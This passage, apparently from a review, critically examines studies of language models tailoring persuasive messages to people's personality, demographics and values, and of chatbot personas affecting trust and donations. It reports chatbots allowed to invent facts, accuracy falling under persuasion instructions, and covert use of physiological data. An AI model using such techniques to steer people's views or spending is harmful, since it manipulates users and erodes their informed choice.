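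These are the most consistent results so far for personality matching with a language model, but they don't prove that anchoring was responsible. Xu and colleagues tested anchoring and free writing in separate experiments, without randomly assigning people between them. In the second experiment, they also told GPT-4 to keep the content substantive and avoid flashy language, which alone could have improved the messages. Each combination had only one pair of messages, so the second set may have been better by chance. A stronger test would generate, say, twenty pairs with anchoring and twenty without, and randomly assign participants to them.

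One result also doesn't fit the idea that anchoring strengthens matching. The effect for conscientious vaccine messages fell from at least 0.64 without anchoring to at most 0.45 with it. Perhaps anchoring removed some useful differences between the original versions. If conscientious people are persuaded by a reason that careless people don't care about, giving everyone the same reasons will weaken the match.

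Xu and colleagues also split participants at the median of each trait and left out those who scored exactly at the median. Analyses with continuous scores gave similar patterns, so this appears not to have distorted the results much. Most participants were in their twenties and nearly all had degrees, so older or less educated people may respond differently. None of the three experiments included a generic message.

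### Topic stereotypes

On the side-by-side scales, participants also showed preferences unrelated to their personality, which correspond to b2. Overall, they preferred the practical smartwatch advertisement to the artistic one, and the extraverted festival advertisement to the introverted one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to topic stereotypes. People think of a smartwatch as a useful device and of a festival as a loud, sociable event, so a message that fits the stereotype seems right to nearly everyone.

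Before the third experiment, three psychologists agreed on which style readers would prefer for each topic, and all four of their predictions were correct. This suggests that readers did not share a preference for one of two texts only because that text was better written.

| Topic | Style with the general advantage | Advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Music festival | High extraversion | 0.65 to 0.74 |
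| Disaster relief | High agreeableness | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Photography workshop | High openness | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Blind boxes | Low conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Bottled water (no stereotype expected) | None | Below 0.20 |

When the stereotype is strong, tailoring can backfire even though the matching effect is real. The largest matching effect in the third experiment was 0.68 standard deviations. Suppose that it belonged to the festival, and take the smallest general advantage for the extraverted style, 0.65. The two halves of the sample would then lie 0.34 above and below that average:

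more extraverted half = 0.65 + 0.34 = 0.99

more introverted half = 0.65 − 0.34 = 0.31

Both numbers are positive, so even the introverts would prefer the extraverted advertisement. An organiser who sent them the quiet version to match their personality would be sending an advertisement they like less.

The open half of the sample was roughly indifferent between the smartwatch advertisements. In the second experiment, the practical advertisement had a general advantage of about 0.18, which for these readers almost cancelled out half of the matching effect (between 0.16 and 0.23). The less open half clearly preferred the practical text. A company could send everyone the practical version without measuring personality and lose almost no persuasive effect. Of the five topics in the third experiment, bottled water is the one where readers with opposite traits are most likely to prefer different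 versions.

### Newer models

Experiments from 2026 with newer models have produced less encouraging results for the Big Five. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, used the July 2025 version of GPT-4o to write short messages encouraging physical activity. Ninety people described five situations from their past week, and the model wrote up to eight messages for each. Half of the attempts included the person's Big Five scores in the prompt. Participants rated 2,345 messages for qualities such as relevance, appropriateness and effectiveness.

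Adding the personality scores didn't detectably change the ratings of individual messages. Giving the model examples or fine-tuning it didn't help either. Unlike Simchon and colleagues, the researchers included random slopes for participants, so people could differ in how much they benefited. The messages already took account of each person's mood, surroundings and plans, which may have left the scores with little to add.

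Hofer and colleagues found that people who received a higher share of personality-informed messages rated all their messages more favourably. The difference between the lowest and highest quarters was about 0.4 points out of 7. They suggest that rapport builds over repeated contact. But the average person rated only 26 messages, so the two groups differed by about three personality-informed messages. Three extra messages that were no better individually seem unlikely to have raised the ratings of all the others. The shares were also not random, because the model decided when to send a message.

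*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured decisions instead of ratings. The researchers had 240 Americans with investment experience rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The model argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation. For half of the participants, it adapted its style to their Big Five profile, for example by using enthusiasm and exclamation marks with extraverts. For another half, chosen independently of the first, it tied its arguments to their age, job, income and values. The facts and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

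The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved between them. They then calculated how much closer participants' rankings came to the model's.

| | Changed their ranking | Average movement towards the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 41% | 1.25 |
| Style fitted to personality | 53% | 1.22 |
| Arguments not fitted to circumstances and values | 35% | 0.98 |
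| Arguments fitted to circumstances and values | 59% | 1.48 |

Fitting the style to personality may have made people more likely to change their ranking, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and the changes didn't bring them closer to the model's view. Fitting the arguments to their lives did bring them closer. Like Ding and Pan's car survey, this suggests that someone's values are more useful to a persuader than their traits, although Rahman and colleagues did not separate the effect of values from that of job or income.

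The result for style doesn't rule out an effect of personality matching on decisions. With 120 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also noticed the adapted style much less than the adapted arguments. Adapting the style raised their ratings of how well the model's style suited them from 4.72 to 5.23 out of 7, whereas adapting the arguments raised ratings of how well the advice suited their situation from 3.39 to 5.57. Because the model kept to the same facts and order, the experiment did not test whether extraverts and introverts want different reasons.

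Some recent studies use simulated readers instead of people. In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026), one language model rewrote corrections of fake news for Big Five profiles, and a second judged them while simulating people with those traits. This may be a cheap way to screen drafts, but real people with those traits may judge the corrections differently.

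### Telling readers about the tailoring

When Matz and colleagues repeated their iPhone experiment, they told one group of participants that an AI had written the advertisements. They told a second group that the AI had also tailored them to different personalities, and told a third group neither. The matching effects did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Judging by the confidence interval for extraversion, a difference between two groups' slopes had to be about 0.26 to be significant, and the slope in the whole sample was only 0.29. Disclosure could therefore have halved the matching effect without producing a significant result. The side-by-side format may also have made the tailoring obvious to the group that received no explanation.

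More importantly, everyone in that experiment saw the same advertisements and filled in the personality questionnaire afterwards, so the researchers had no reason to tell participants that an advertisement had been chosen to match their profile. People may react more strongly to being told this. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which advertisements became much less effective when people learned that the advertiser had used information about them in unacceptable ways, such as inferring it without their consent.

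Still, noticing the tailoring may not protect people much. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a pop-up warned people about targeting, but the advertisements kept their advantage. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants whose circumstances and values the model used recognised that it was tailoring its advice to them and said that it had influenced them more. They still moved further towards a ranking that the researchers had assigned to the model in advance.

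## Whether tailoring beats a good message written for everyone

Most experiments on personality matching compare matched messages with mismatched ones. That comparison can show that personality matters, but it is little help in deciding whether tailoring is worth the effort. An advertiser who decides against tailoring would send everyone the same advertisement, which may be a good one, rather than send extraverts an advertisement written for introverts.

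Here are some invented average ratings on a seven-point scale: 5.0 for matched messages, 4.9 for generic ones and 4.4 for mismatched ones. The differences are

matched − mismatched = 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6

matched − generic = 5.0 − 4.9 = 0.1

generic − mismatched = 4.9 − 4.4 = 0.5

A researcher who tests only matched and mismatched messages will find a gap of 0.6 and may report all of it as the benefit of personalising, although the advertiser gains only 0.1 over a message written for everyone. The other 0.5 is the harm done by the mismatched message, which nobody would send on purpose. The 0.1 gain is also much harder to detect, because a difference one sixth as large takes about 36 times as many participants.

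Errors in readers' profiles can turn the small gain into a loss. If the advertiser sent the two tailored versions out at random, the average rating would be 4.7, halfway between 5.0 and 4.4. Perfect profiles would raise it by 0.3. If the benefit of a match grows in proportion to a reader's distance from the average, imperfect profiles achieve only part of that:

average rating = 4.7 + 0.3r

where r is the correlation between the inferred trait scores and the real ones. With r = 0.4 the average is 4.82, which is worse than the generic message. Tailoring only draws level at r = 0.67. General-purpose models achieve 0.2 to 0.3 from social media posts, and even the guided conversations with Gemini reached only 0.58 for extraversion. With these ratings, an advertiser without questionnaire scores should send everyone the generic message.

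### Political messages tailored by GPT-4

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested all three kinds of message on 8,587 Americans. Participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. The July 2023 version of GPT-4 then wrote each of them a roughly 200-word argument on one of four political issues.

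For one group, the model received between one and nine of the reader's own details. For a second group it received incorrect details, and for a third it received none and had to persuade "a person". A control group read no message. Everyone answered five questions about the issue. The table shows how much more each group supported the position than the control group did, in percentage points.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
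|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The NATO result is a real case of the problem in the invented example. Generic messages did significantly better than both tailored and falsely tailored ones. But tailored messages did nearly six times as well as falsely tailored ones, so an experiment with only those two groups would have seemed to strongly support microtargeting.

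Across all four issues, the difference between tailored and generic messages was not significant. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so the tailored messages are unlikely to have had an advantage of more than one point. The generic messages clearly beat the falsely tailored ones. Each extra detail GPT-4 was given about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

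One possible reason is that GPT-4 hardly tailored the messages. When researchers asked participants what sort of person would find their message persuasive, those who had read a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. GPT-4 was also instructed to hide its use of personal details in the tailored messages, which may have made them vaguer. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that the model may have had wrong or stereotyped ideas about what each group believes, or that the best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone.

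*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments run in May 2024. One, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against the participant's existing view, or for an assigned side if they had none. It used a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn debate or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out people's own reasons for changing their minds. For the tailored message, the model received the participant's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology.

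Most of these approaches changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. The interviews generally did worst. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, which rules out a large benefit from tailoring. But they could have missed a gain of 1 point, which would make a tailored message a third more effective than a generic one that changes attitudes by 3 points.

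Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence. The summaries for tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily, although the full texts differed. The researchers regard this as a strength because the quality of the argument was about the same in both groups. But it also means the experiment mostly tested a change of presentation. A persuader who knows that someone runs a small farm might want to use a different argument about immigration rather than reword the same one.

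Both of these studies tailored messages to demographic and political information, not Big Five scores. They show that a model can have a lot of information about someone and still fail to improve on a generic message.

### Demographics or psychology

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who both worked on the 2024 experiments with ChatGPT advertisements, objected to the first of these studies in a published letter. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough. They also thought the result unsurprising because the model had only "simple sociodemographics", rather than the "rich psychological characteristics" used in their own research.

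In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that the tailoring was slight and say they never concluded that personalisation cannot work. They find the second objection puzzling, since decades of political science have linked party, race, age and gender to people's political attitudes and to the messages they respond to. Campaigns also have access to this information, but seldom to psychological profiles. They also point out that their study measured attitude change in a large randomised experiment, unlike several of the studies cited against them, including the one by Matz and colleagues.

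The point about what campaigns know is a good reason to study demographic tailoring, but it doesn't show that psychological tailoring would fail if a campaign had the data. The point about attitude change is a stronger objection to personality matching, because the evidence for matching comes mainly from ratings of advertisements. In the preregistered iPhone experiment, matching affected the ratings but had no detectable effect on how much people would pay.

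Teeny and Matz's later review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), classifies studies by the type of personal information they use, how complex the personalisation is and how the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight's article about the review, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), says the common theme of this research is that individualised messages get better results than generic ones. That fits the results for the tailored advertisements for a trip to Rome, but not those of the political experiments.

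The article also reports Teeny's view that demographic information may be too broad. In his example, an advertiser shows a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film, not knowing that the fan can't stand dragons and elves. This is a good argument for knowing people's tastes, but a Big Five profile wouldn't reveal that dislike either. "Psychological characteristics" can mean tastes, values, motives or traits, and these may not be equally useful. In the investment experiment with GPT-5.4, arguments fitted to people's values and circumstances moved their rankings towards the model's, while a style fitted to their Big Five profile did not. So even if Teeny and Matz are right about psychological data in general, they could be wrong about the Big Five.

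That experiment and the one on physical activity messages compared Big Five tailoring with an untailored alternative, and neither found a clear benefit. But neither experiment used a personality profile to change the content of an otherwise generic message.

### Ten cents for six charities

Tailored messages have sometimes beaten generic ones when small amounts of real money were at stake. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, 658 Americans in one experiment and 642 in another each read one social media post from each of six cancer charities. They could divide a bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one post addressed to the reader's demographic group (such as older, religious, right-leaning men), one addressed to a different group, and one generic post.

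In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, correct tailoring increased donations and false tailoring made almost no difference. Participants gave an average of 13.7 per cent of their bonus to each correctly tailored post, 11.1 per cent to each generic one and 11.0 per cent to each falsely tailored one.

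The researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain the change. Sixteen students and graduates in behavioural science wrote the human posts for the first experiment, often for groups they didn't belong to. For the second, ordinary Americans wrote new posts for people like themselves, and perhaps they knew what would appeal to their own group. But the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, and the difference between the two experiments may be due to chance.

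The ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts in the second experiment are strikingly close to the invented example at the start:

| | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.5 donation posts | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

Readers found the tailored posts no more persuasive than the generic ones, and the whole gap came from the falsely tailored posts.

It is also hard to tell from the donations whether tailoring would raise a charity's income. All six posts appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents, so a tailored post could do well by taking money from the others. To find out whether tailoring makes people give more in total, researchers would have to show some people only tailored posts and others only generic ones.

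### What makes language models persuasive

Personalisation appears to be one of the weaker ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation.

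The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with this information, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. None of the methods used personality scores. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes.

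| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

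The benefit of personalisation is probably real, since its confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points. But the average conversation in these experiments changed attitudes by 9.4 points, so personalisation made conversations only about 5 per cent more effective. Choosing replies with a predictive model helped commercial models by an average of 0.63 points, which is much less than it helped open models and not far above the benefit of personalisation.

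However, this comparison understates how much these chatbots adapted to people. Someone who worries about the cost of a policy will usually say so in conversation, and even a chatbot with no profile can then talk about cost. The 0.43 points are the gain from advance information when the model was already adapting to the person's replies. The gain could be higher for an advertisement, which gets no replies.

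The number of facts mattered more than personalisation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the study, each additional checkable claim went with an increase of 0.30 points, so personalisation was worth about as much as one or two more claims. One of the strategies, moral reframing, is a form of tailoring that presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. It did worse than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective strategy, telling the model to focus on information, also made the models less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent otherwise.

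Generic text from older models was already about as persuasive as human writing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, using models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero, although results varied widely between studies. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalisation. In that study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 debated people and outperformed human opponents when it had demographic information about the other person. Because the meta-analysis mostly covers untailored messages, it can't show how much tailoring adds.

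*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that were told to persuade by providing information. The models changed attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In the donation test, the model raised gifts to Save the Children by 21.3 per cent of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 per cent for professional fundraisers. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

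The models' main advantage over the debaters was how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters they had coached. Across the 13 groups in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, and a limit of about 50 words also leaves less room for explanations or answers to objections. But human persuaders who relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts did no better than the others.

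The researchers mention one possible explanation, that a message with more claims is more likely to include the one that convinces a particular reader. Suppose ten arguments each persuade a different tenth of readers, and a personality profile lets the model guess the right one for a reader 30 per cent of the time. A generic message that presents any four of the ten would persuade 40 per cent of readers. If claims work this way, tailoring should help most when space is short, as in a slogan or a push notification, and least in a long conversation.

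It would also explain why generic messages do so well even if people differ in what persuades them. Alternatively, people may differ less than marketers think. In the comparison with human experts, the models' advantage was significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. It varied significantly with only two of 14 characteristics, people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. These results are about the gap between AI and human experts, but they don't suggest that an information-heavy approach works only on a particular type of person.

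*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a very different kind of personalisation. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets debated GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. In some conversations, the model secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Before participants learned about this, they rated those conversations 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the others 2.33. Over the whole study, they moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them.

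These are large effects, but the measurements may not have caused them. In the ordinary conversations, the model received neither the data nor the instructions to adapt. It also asked questions in 92 per cent of its replies, compared with 68 per cent when it had the data, so participants may have preferred a chatbot that made its case more directly. Giving the model another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would show whether the data mattered. If the data did matter, the result would support adapting to how someone feels at the moment, whereas a Big Five profile describes how they usually are.

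### A decisive trial for the Big Five

To test whether Big Five tailoring is worth doing, researchers would need at least five randomly assigned groups. One would read something unrelated. The other four would each read a different message: a generic one, one written for their own personality, one written for the opposite personality, and one tailored to their demographics.

| Comparison | What it would show |
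|---|---|
| Own personality and generic | Whether tailoring is worthwhile |
| Own personality and opposite personality | Whether the content of the profile matters |
| Generic and opposite personality | How much harm a wrong profile does |
| Own personality and demographics | Whether Teeny and Matz are right about the better kind of data |

A fair test of tailoring needs a strong generic message. MIT News describes a microtargeting study that tested messages in a first phase to find one. In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw either the best-performing message from the first phase, a random message, a message that a machine-learning model chose for them based on up to four personal characteristics, or only basic information about the issue. A Big Five trial could also test its generic messages first, as long as the researchers put equal effort into the tailored ones. If they compare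 the best of twenty generic drafts with the first draft for each personality, they will underestimate tailoring.

The tailored and generic messages should have about the same length and number of claims, since a tailored message could otherwise win just by being more informative. Within that limit, the model should be free to choose different reasons for different readers. Researchers should test many messages of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually persuasive advertisement. They should also check which personality the generic message suits. A practical smartwatch advertisement, for example, is close to what GPT-4 wrote for traditional people, even if it is meant for everyone.

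Participants should complete a full personality questionnaire some days beforehand, so that it doesn't give away the purpose of the study. Tailoring is most likely to work with questionnaire scores, so if it fails with them, there is little reason to try it with scores inferred from Facebook posts. The main outcomes should be attitudes and an action such as signing a petition or donating, because a message can change one without changing the other.

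Such a trial would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point attitude scale. This assumes that attitudes have a standard deviation of about 20 points after accounting for people's initial views. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points, the average benefit of personalisation in the British experiments, would take about 34,000 people in each group.

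## When the personality belongs to the chatbot

A charity can make its chatbot sound cheerful or grave to every donor without knowing anything about them. It needs a donor's personality profile only if it wants the chatbot's personality to match the donor's.

### How a voice might persuade

People often treat computers like people. As Rahman and Desai (2025) recount in *Vibe Check*, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found in the 1990s that people are polite to computers and prefer ones that mirror their own personality. A chatbot's expressed personality could therefore persuade in the same ways a person's does. People may believe a claim because the speaker seems honest or competent, or agree to a request because they like the speaker, perhaps for seeming similar to them.

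All of these explanations involve two steps:

effect on the decision = effect of the personality on the impression × effect of the impression on the decision

If a warm voice raises trust by half a point, and each point of trust adds €1 to a donation, the voice adds €0.50 to the donation. Many experiments measure only the first of these effects, by asking people what they think of the chatbot.

### Eight fundraisers

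*The Bots of Persuasion* measured both impressions and donations. In the study, 360 adults from the EU and the UK who had given to charity before chatted with GPT-4o for three minutes. The model played a fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. Each of its eight versions was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each participant talked to one version, chosen at random, and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

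The researchers drew these three dimensions from work on emotion and charitable giving, not from the Big Five. Pessimism overlaps somewhat with neuroticism, and authority with the assertiveness facet of extraversion. The results therefore show the effects a chatbot's manner can have, but are only indirect evidence about Big Five traits.

Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots (p = 0.07). With about 45 people per chatbot, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Authority and reasoning style made no detectable difference on their own either. People gave somewhat more to the pessimistic chatbots than to the optimistic ones, even though they found the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent.

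The evidence that the chatbot's optimism or pessimism affected donations is weak. The researchers report a p-value of 0.05, but their test statistic gives 0.053, just above the usual threshold for significance. They also tested three dimensions. If none of them had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 15 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. Optimism or pessimism accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in donations, and the researchers had predicted the opposite effect in their preregistration. They call the result marginal when they report it, but later write that participants "donated significantly more".

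Even if the difference is real, it may not come from the chatbot's personality. The researchers instructed the pessimistic chatbots to focus on loss and death and the optimistic ones to focus on success stories. A donor could reasonably conclude that a charity with many successes needs the money less. The researchers also allowed all eight chatbots to make up realistic facts and stories, so participants heard different claims about the charity.

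The chatbots' effects on impressions were clearer. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37, while a rational style raised competence by 0.36. Pessimism also lowered participants' own mood by 1.85 points. People who trusted their chatbot more gave more, by €0.97 per point, and each point of competence went with another €0.92. If those figures described cause and effect, pessimism should have reduced donations:

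(−0.22 × €0.97) + (−0.37 × €0.92) = −€0.55

People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but, if anything, donated more. Something else about these chatbots may have more than made up for the lost trust, or trust may not have caused the donations. For example, someone who loves animals may give generously and also think well of whoever is raising money for them.

The researchers suggest that people donated to relieve the bad mood the pessimistic chatbots had put them in. But participants in a better mood gave more, by €0.52 per point, which does not favour this explanation. This correlation between people does not rule it out either. The researchers did not test whether pessimism affected donations through mood.

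The three styles were also hard to separate. In a check with 193 other people, 89 per cent identified whether their chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59 per cent could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. When a submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than one in four recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a submissive manner persuades.

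### Credibility and the Big Five

Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, varied the Big Five traits directly. They had GPT-4 answer questions about landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film, then rewrite each answer in the voice of someone high or low in one trait while keeping the facts the same. Each of the 190 participants read three answers for a single trait, one high, one low and one unaltered.

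Participants found answers more credible when the chatbot seemed conscientious or agreeable, and less credible when it seemed extraverted or neurotic, though the researchers had expected extraversion to help. Perhaps people don't need enthusiasm when they ask a practical question, such as how long to boil spaghetti.

These results relate credibility to the personality that readers perceived, but readers rated credibility first. Someone who had just rated an answer accurate and complete may have called its author conscientious for that reason. The study also measured only readers' impressions and didn't ask them to decide anything based on the answers.

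### Similar or complementary

A chatbot's personality may also appeal to some people more than others. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, describe two opposing hypotheses. The similarity-attraction hypothesis is that people get on best with a machine that resembles them, while the complementarity hypothesis is that they prefer one that differs from them, so a disorganised person, for example, would like a conscientious assistant.

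The interaction test can distinguish similarity from complementarity here too, with the chatbot's personality in place of the message. Similarity helps if the interaction coefficient, b3, is positive, while a negative b3 is evidence for complementarity.

Research from before language models supports both hypotheses. Rahman and Desai cite one experiment in which extraverts preferred an extraverted computer voice, and another in which people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. Which personality people prefer may depend on what the machine is for. A review passage in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) suggests that people prefer similar agents for emotional support but often favour authoritative or knowledgeable ones for help with decisions. A chatbot that gives financial advice to a worried customer would have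 to provide both kinds of help.

### Sharing a personality or an opinion

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026; first published November 2025) compared two kinds of similarity between a person and a chatbot, in personality and in opinion. A thousand British adults spent three to five minutes talking to GPT-5 about an issue such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers randomly made the chatbot extraverted or introverted, and had it argue one side of the issue or the other.

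The researchers measured participants' extraversion with the BFI-2, kept it as a continuous score from −2 to 2, and tested its interaction with the chatbot's assigned personality. They did not calculate a similarity score or sort people into matched and mismatched pairs. They treated opinions the same way, using participants' answers to four questions about the issue asked before the conversation.

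The table shows the trust (out of 5) that their personality model predicts for users one point below and one point above the midpoint of the extraversion scale.

| User | Extraverted chatbot | Introverted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 3.47 | 3.17 |
| Extraverted | 3.39 | 3.56 |

Introverts and extraverts each put more trust in the chatbot with the opposite personality, so b3 is negative (−0.23). It was also negative for competence and satisfaction. Almost all of the pattern comes from the introverted chatbot, which introverts disliked, while both groups trusted the extraverted one about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

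Sharing an opinion with the chatbot mattered more than sharing a personality. Participants found a chatbot that agreed with them more trustworthy, competent, warm and satisfying. The standardized effect on trust was 0.22 for a shared opinion and −0.07 for a shared personality.

GPT-5 was about as persuasive with an extraverted personality as with an introverted one. Participants rated the extraverted chatbot 3.63 out of 5 for persuasiveness and the introverted one 3.58, and similarity in personality had no significant effect on these ratings. Opinions moved slightly towards the chatbot's side, by 0.198 points with the extraverted chatbot and 0.200 with the introverted one. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true difference between these shifts is unlikely to be more than about 0.08 points in either direction.

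People rated a chatbot that shared their view as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. According to the researchers' model, someone who started one point against a proposal moved 0.38 points towards a chatbot that supported it, while someone who started one point in favour didn't move.

Some of that gap is probably a statistical artefact. People who give unusually strong answers the first time tend to give more moderate ones the second time, even if nobody has talked to them. This moves them towards a chatbot that disagrees with them and away from one that agrees. The experiment had no group that discussed something unrelated, so the size of the artefact is unknown. The artefact doesn't affect the comparison between the extraverted and introverted chatbots, because the researchers assigned those at random.

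The introverted chatbot may also not have been introverted enough. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) found that people recognised their extraverted and average chatbots but not the introverted one. Eder and colleagues relied on GPT-5 to classify 50 simulated conversations, and it was 94 per cent accurate. Still, participants found the extraverted chatbot clearly warmer (3.42 against 3.03), so they noticed some difference.

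### Chatbots that mirror the user

Other experiments suggest that people respond better to a chatbot whose personality resembles their own. In one experiment from *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 97 people chatted freely with two versions of GPT-4, one extraverted and one introverted. They knew they were talking to an AI and had to judge whether they would get along with it if it were a person. More extraverted participants felt closer to the extraverted version. This result may differ from that of the GPT-5 experiment because people may want different things from a friend and from an opponent in a debate.

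The measure of closeness also favours similarity, because two of its six questions are about whether the chatbot seemed similar to or different from the participant. An extravert who correctly recognises an extraverted chatbot will score higher on those questions without necessarily liking it more.

In a later experiment, Castiello and colleagues used all five traits. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's own profile in one conversation and the opposite profile in another, and the 100 participants felt closer to the version that mirrored them. But the opposite of a typical profile is an unpleasant one. Rahman and Desai's participants, for example, averaged 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 3.7 for conscientiousness. Reversing those scores around the midpoint gives 2.0 and 2.3, so most people would be comparing a friendly, organised chatbot with a rude, careless one. They might prefer the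 first even if they were rude and careless themselves. A fairer test would compare a chatbot that mirrors the participant with one that mirrors somebody else.

Rahman and Desai's own experiment has a related problem. They had 150 Americans plan a day in New York with a version of GPT-4o that was low, medium or high on all five traits at once (with neuroticism scored as emotional stability). Participants rated their intention to use such a chatbot highest for the medium version, at 5.26 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the low version and 4.58 for the high one, although the difference between medium and high narrowly missed significance.

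The researchers then calculated how similar each user was to their chatbot:

similarity = 1 − √(sum of the five squared differences) / √80

where √80 is the largest possible distance on five scales from 1 to 5. Take a user who scores 4 on every trait. The high chatbot counts as 5 on each and the medium one as 3, so both are one point away on all five traits, and the similarity is 1 − √5/√80, or 0.75. The low chatbot counts as 1, which gives 1 − √45/√80, or 0.25.

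Similarity correlated with all six of the users' ratings, with coefficients between 0.23 and 0.30. But people's personality scores are mostly in the middle or above it, so the similarity score largely reflects which chatbot someone received. The median similarity was 0.72 with the medium chatbot, 0.54 with the high one and 0.30 with the low one. Once Rahman and Desai controlled for the chatbot, similarity explained at most another 2.5 per cent of the variation in any rating they report, and only the result for trust was statistically significant, barely (p = 0.049). The simplest reading is that people like a moderate travel assistant, whatever their own personality.

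### Personality in shared work

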